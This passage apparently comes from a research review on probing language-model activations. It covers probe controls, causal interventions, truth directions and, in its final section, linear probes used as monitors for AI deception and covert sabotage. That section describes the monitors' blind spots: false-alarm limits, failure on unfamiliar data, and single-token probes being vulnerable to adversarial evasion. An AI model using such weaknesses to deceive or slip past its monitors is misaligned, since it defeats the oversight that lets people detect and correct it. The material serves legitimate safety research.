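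*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. The control labels are determined by the identity of the word, which the vectors also encode. In the table, the same linear probe has a control accuracy between 65% and 76% depending on the vectors, which supports this objection. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recognise words in a given layer.

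### Probe controls in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies design controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation vector from a written solution would produce the correct answer when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in a solution succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a vector's position. The control shuffles labels only among vectors at the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position to predict them.

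The study measured performance by AUROC (also called AUC), where guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Probes may also rely on other shortcuts, which require different controls. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares probes for word categories with a probe that receives only superficial properties of each token, such as its length and frequency. Grammatical sentences usually have a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, so *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the original probes were detecting probability, this change in training data should ruin their accuracy on new sentences.

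The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every input gets its own random label, the labels have no structure that carries over to held-out inputs. Held-out control accuracy is then always at chance, so subtracting it from the accuracy on the real task does not reveal any shortcut.

Another kind of control repeats the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people when the data were analysed with standard statistics. The paper recommends comparing the trained network's score with the scores of B randomised networks. If k of them score at least as high, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so the lowest possible p-value with 100 random networks is about 0.01.

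The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment of film reviews in BERT.** Every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, and the average over a sentence reveals which words it contains.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The word embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top lowered this to about 0.38, while the last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

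These tests measure what the trained layers add, so the first result does not mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The comparison is easier to interpret when a probe cannot solve the task from the input words. *Inside the Loop* (2026), for example, studied transformers that follow a chain of steps through a permutation, and probes on an untrained version stayed within 0.008 of chance.

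A reliable comparison needs more than one random network. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, found that scores for two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

Low probe accuracy can mislead too. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions while the model was still reasoning. A linear probe reached 32% accuracy, but a probe that combined the vectors of many tokens reached 88%. The second kind of probe scored 28% when trained on random labels, so it had not simply learned the task. The linear probe failed because no single token's vector reliably contained the answer in linear form.

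### Four claims about a concept

The statement that a model "represents" a concept can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | Held-out probe accuracy, compared with matched controls and random networks | The probe may detect something correlated with the concept, or miss information spread over several tokens |
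| It is separable with high capacity | Manifold capacity, compared with shuffled labels | Capacity counts every possible hyperplane, including ones that no later layer uses |
| The model reads it out | Comparison of the probe with the model's own answers | Both can be right for different reasons, and the model can fail only because of the answer format |
| The model uses it causally | Ablation, patching or steering, compared with random directions | Backup mechanisms can hide an effect, and unnatural activations can create one |

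Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A node's value in a written Boolean solution stayed decodable after its capacity had collapsed, and some prompts produced high capacity with poor answers. A concept can also be causally important where it is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors at the objects' positions affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those vectors no longer affected the answer. By then, the model had gathered the count in the token it uses for classification.

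*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests readout by injecting one of nine sentences into a model's activations and asking the model which one it was. It compares the model's choice with that of a probe trained on a later layer. If only the probe is right, the information is present in that layer, but the model's answer does not reflect it.

Agreement between a probe's answers and the model's is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. The informative cases are the ones the model gets wrong, because a probe that reads what the model uses should tend to make the same mistakes.

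### Ablation, patching and steering

Causal tests change an activation vector x and run the rest of the model from there. Let w be a unit vector, such as a probe's normalized weight vector.

- Ablation removes the component along w, which gives x − (w·x)w.
- Patching replaces that component with the one from another input's vector c, which gives x + (w·c − w·x)w.
- Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction, which gives x + αw.

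*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that ablating a feature suggests whether it is necessary on the tested inputs, and steering with it suggests whether it is sufficient in a given context.

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses if another feature can serve as a backup. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, although the output depends entirely on the two of them. In language models, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The study used steering instead, but acknowledged that steering produces activations the model would not normally have.

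Patching can also make an unused feature look important. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0 on normal inputs, but later layers would respond if it changed. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, even though the model doesn't normally use either coordinate for the concept.

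Random directions of the same size are a useful control, but they do not rule out this error. A better check is whether the intervention has predictable effects on tasks that were not used to choose the direction.

### Calendar circles and base-10 addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model could in principle move halfway round its circle of months instead, and Engels and colleagues reported that the related Llama 3 8B uses its circles for such sums.

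The researchers searched for small subspaces at the last token where patching would change the answer predictably. The month and the offset combine at layer 18. When they patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14 or 114 instead of a month. Over 60% of such patches produced the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. A position on a 12-month circle could not have produced 14, because 14 and 2 are the same point on it.

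This kind of search can find artificial directions like the diagonal in the example above, so its results need independent support. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes only on ordinary addition and used them to steer the model's answers for months, weekdays and hours. The probes decode the sum's position on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit, such as 4, 14 and 24, share a position. The model therefore computes with circles, but their periods match the decimal system rather than the calendar.

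They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write to these circles. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. Steering worked with the features at ten times their normal size, which suggests that they do not fully control the answer. The calendar circle also appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model converts the sum to a month, so the model could still use the circle in that step.

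Even a representation with a demonstrated causal role may not explain why a model improves. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on month questions, which raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9% on a set that included much larger offsets. The decimal circles also became sharper, but copying them into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training the model to sharpen the circles, with no training on its answers, raised accuracy to 73.3%, evidently because it also changed other parts of the representation.

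### True and false statements

The most studied case is Marks and Tegmark's truth direction, which worked across topics and sentence structures. But in 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes from an earlier study failed on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

Bürger and colleagues explained such failures in the same year with two directions, a general truth direction t_G and a direction t_P that depends on polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. We can write τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A statement's truth then contributes

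τt_G + τp·t_P

to its activation vector. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement is τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). When t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gets negated statements systematically wrong.

For statements about cities, the product τp is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Suppose a model represents only this match and the presence of "not". A statement is true if the pair matches and "not" is absent, or if the pair doesn't match and "not" is present. This is an XOR problem, so no hyperplane can separate true from false across both affirmative and negated statements. The general truth direction adds the coordinate needed to separate them.

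Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it worked well only from the middle layers onwards. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. The shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t_G explained more after that. The failure on negation therefore shows only that the model has not yet computed truth in the early layers.

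*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also suggested that success on negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, which is a low threshold for a truth detector.

Truth probes transfer less reliably to new kinds of task. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became decodable later for arithmetic than for facts, and that probes generalised much less well when a statement took several steps to check. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks and that most pairs of probes have a cosine below 0.5. The failed transfer is stronger evidence against a shared truth direction than the cosines are. In 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the average for random directions, so a cosine somewhat below 0.5 would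 still indicate a shared component.

Poor transfer also doesn't prove that the model lacks a general truth direction, because a probe trained on one task may learn a different direction that works equally well on that task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model says what the user wants to hear. When a probe was trained on lies told under instructions that reversed what counts as a good answer, its AUROC on ordinary truths was only about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the types did well on each of them, so these datasets share a truth direction, though it might not work for a new type of lie.

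*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem with training probes only on examples where the model answers truthfully. In these examples, the truth always matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe can learn either one. The two differ when the model answers falsely. Probes trained only on compliant examples had an average AUROC of 0.376 outside their training domain across four models. At the final layer, they scored near zero where probes trained on both compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000.

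In one comparison from the same study, two probes were both perfect on held-out compliant examples. On the same trials from another condition, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other had an AUROC of 0.080, which means it ranked nearly all pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this difference.

These results concern decodability. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth direction affects a model's answers. They studied Bürger's probe in Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activation vectors into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were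 in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number of features. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The direction that best predicts truth thus includes many features with little effect on the answer.

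The design accounts for part of this contrast, because the shared features qualified only if they strongly affected the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, the rates were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The flips also went almost entirely from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one set), so the intervention shifted the model towards one answer without making it more truthful.

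### Probes as monitors for deception

A monitor that only raises an alarm needs a signal that stays correlated with deception wherever the monitor runs and rarely appears in honest behaviour. The signal doesn't have to come from features the model uses.

Early results from linear probes for deception were promising. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, trained such probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception.

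But a probe with a high AUROC can have a low detection rate when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on recorded runs of AI agents using tools, and the probe's AUROC was 0.979.

| False alarms allowed, per neutral turn | Runs with falsification that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 1% | 18.9% |

The false-alarm rate applies to each turn, and a run can have many turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one in about a third of honest 20-turn runs. If one run in 1,000 involved falsification, fewer than one in 500 flagged runs would actually involve it. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would improve these figures, but a monitor performing at this level could only select runs for further checks.

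Google's Gemini produced the runs, but the activation vectors came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the text, but it could not show whether Gemini itself represented its behaviour as deceptive.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with other monitors at a false-positive rate of 1%. It trained the probes on up to 152,980 examples of true and false statements and tested them on agents in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for covert sabotage. For each agent, the best probe flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either a separate language model reading the transcript or the agent's own reports. Choosing the best probe for each agent favours the probes somewhat, and the gap was smaller by AUROC. For Kimi K3, two kinds of more elaborate probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble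 of linear probes.

Unfamiliar data remain the main difficulty. The deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) were almost perfect on data like their training set, where the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions. Most also scored above 0.95 on an unfamiliar set built the same way. On a role-playing set, where the answers themselves were deceptive, the best probe scored only 0.706. Apollo's probe had scored 0.964 on that set with Llama 3.3 70B, and the study suggests that the larger model may explain the difference.

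However, model size is unlikely to be a general explanation. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with standard training performed worse on new writing styles when the Gemma 3 model was larger. Adding varied styles to the probes' training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model, so the apparent effect of size came from narrow training data.

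Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that more general training is enough. A single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on knowing the type in advance, which may not be possible with a deployed model. They also report false alarms on honest responses, and recommend that organisations define the threats they want to detect and train a probe for each.

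Whether the model uses the features a monitor depends on still matters for how long the monitor keeps working. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's score about five times as much as ablating the shared features, but changed fewer answers. Further training could alter such features and disable a monitor that depends on them without changing the model's behaviour. Deliberate evasion is also a risk. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites adversarial tests from 2025 by Gupta and Jenner, in which monitors that score single tokens became highly vulnerable, while probes that take the highest score across all tokens or combine tokens through attention remained robust.
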